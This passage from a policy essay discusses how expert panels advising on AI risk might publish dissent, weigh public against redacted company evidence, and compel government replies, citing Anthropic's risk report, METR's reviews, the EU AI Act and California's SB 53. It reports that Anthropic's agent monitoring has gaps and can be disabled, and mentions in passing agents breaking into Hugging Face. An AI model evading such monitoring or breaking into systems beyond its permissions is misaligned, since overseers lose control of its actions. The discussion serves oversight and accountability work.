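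Publishing disagreement is risky because people who want to do nothing will quote whichever expert supports them. When the EPA first proposed to withdraw its finding on greenhouse gases in 2025, it could point to five dissenting scientists, and an AI company could easily find as many. If a panel gives every minority opinion a paragraph, readers may think the experts are evenly divided when 38 out of 40 agree.

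Counting the members on each side would prevent much of this. Germany's Ethics Council did so on embryo testing, and parliament was still able to legislate. For forecasts, a panel could also ask members on both sides to give a date and say what evidence would change their minds. Readers could later check who was right, which the usual agreed wording makes almost impossible. A panel would not need to publish a dissent on matters the evidence has settled, such as whether the agents broke into Hugging Face.

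### Public evidence or company data

Public evidence lets critics check an academy committee's work, but it may give the committee a misleading picture of a company that publishes only part of what it knows.

Anthropic assessed the dangers of its own models in its August *Risk Report* (2026) and published a redacted version. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admits in the public version that its monitoring does not cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic redacted the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data, where they might help someone, or a future model, evade the monitoring.

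Three METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The examples Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A committee using only public documents would therefore probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

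The October reviewers saw only the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. The Japanese journalist Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR evaluators almost the same access as its own risk assessment staff, along with company hardware and workspace, and could no longer veto what they published.

Greater access came with limits on what could be published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers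 therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points where a second opinion would be most useful.

Some critics do not think METR has earned that trust. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that the company can take away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

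Gyges is right about authority. But the October review is some evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic tells it, because the review sharply criticised the report while Anthropic still had a veto. Refusing access would also leave outsiders dependent on documents that make the safeguards look better than they are.

It would be better to give advisers a legal right to company information, so that a company cannot withdraw access after an unwelcome finding. Under the EU's AI Act, the scientific panel, whose members have already signed confidentiality declarations, can ask the Commission to demand information from a company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A state panel allowed to read these summaries would know far more than one that relied on company websites.

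Advisers should also tell readers what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR declared whether any redacted information had been important to its conclusions. SB 53 generally requires companies to describe and justify their redactions and to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can check the original if something goes wrong.

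### Whether governments must reply

None of the earlier academy reports forced a government to make a decision. The British academies came closest by requesting two independent reviews in their nanotechnology report. Without the first review, which showed how little ministers had spent on research into the risks, the government's friendly reply in 2005 might have made the report look successful.

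That history is also the main reason to doubt that a duty to reply would achieve much. Officials can accept a recommendation "in principle", promise to keep the matter under review and do nothing. The EPA was supposed to consider the American academies' advice on greenhouse gases, but it did the opposite of what that advice supported. A duty to reply might even lead advisers to recommend only what ministers were likely to accept.

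A useful duty to respond would therefore require the government to answer each recommendation separately, saying whether it will act, which official is responsible and by what date. Someone outside the government would check afterwards. This would make inaction visible while there is still time to argue about it, though it cannot make an unwilling government act. For gene drives, it might have shortened the three and a half years that NIH waited before consulting its advisers.

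For urgent dangers, the EU's two-week limit is the most promising approach, because it applies to a single decision about a particular AI model. But the AI Office can still decide within those two weeks to do nothing. The panel could put more pressure on the office by publishing each alert, without sensitive details, along with the office's reasons for acting or not. Publishing an alert would reveal to a company's competitors and attackers that one of its models has a problem, so the panel might sometimes have to wait until the company had fixed it.
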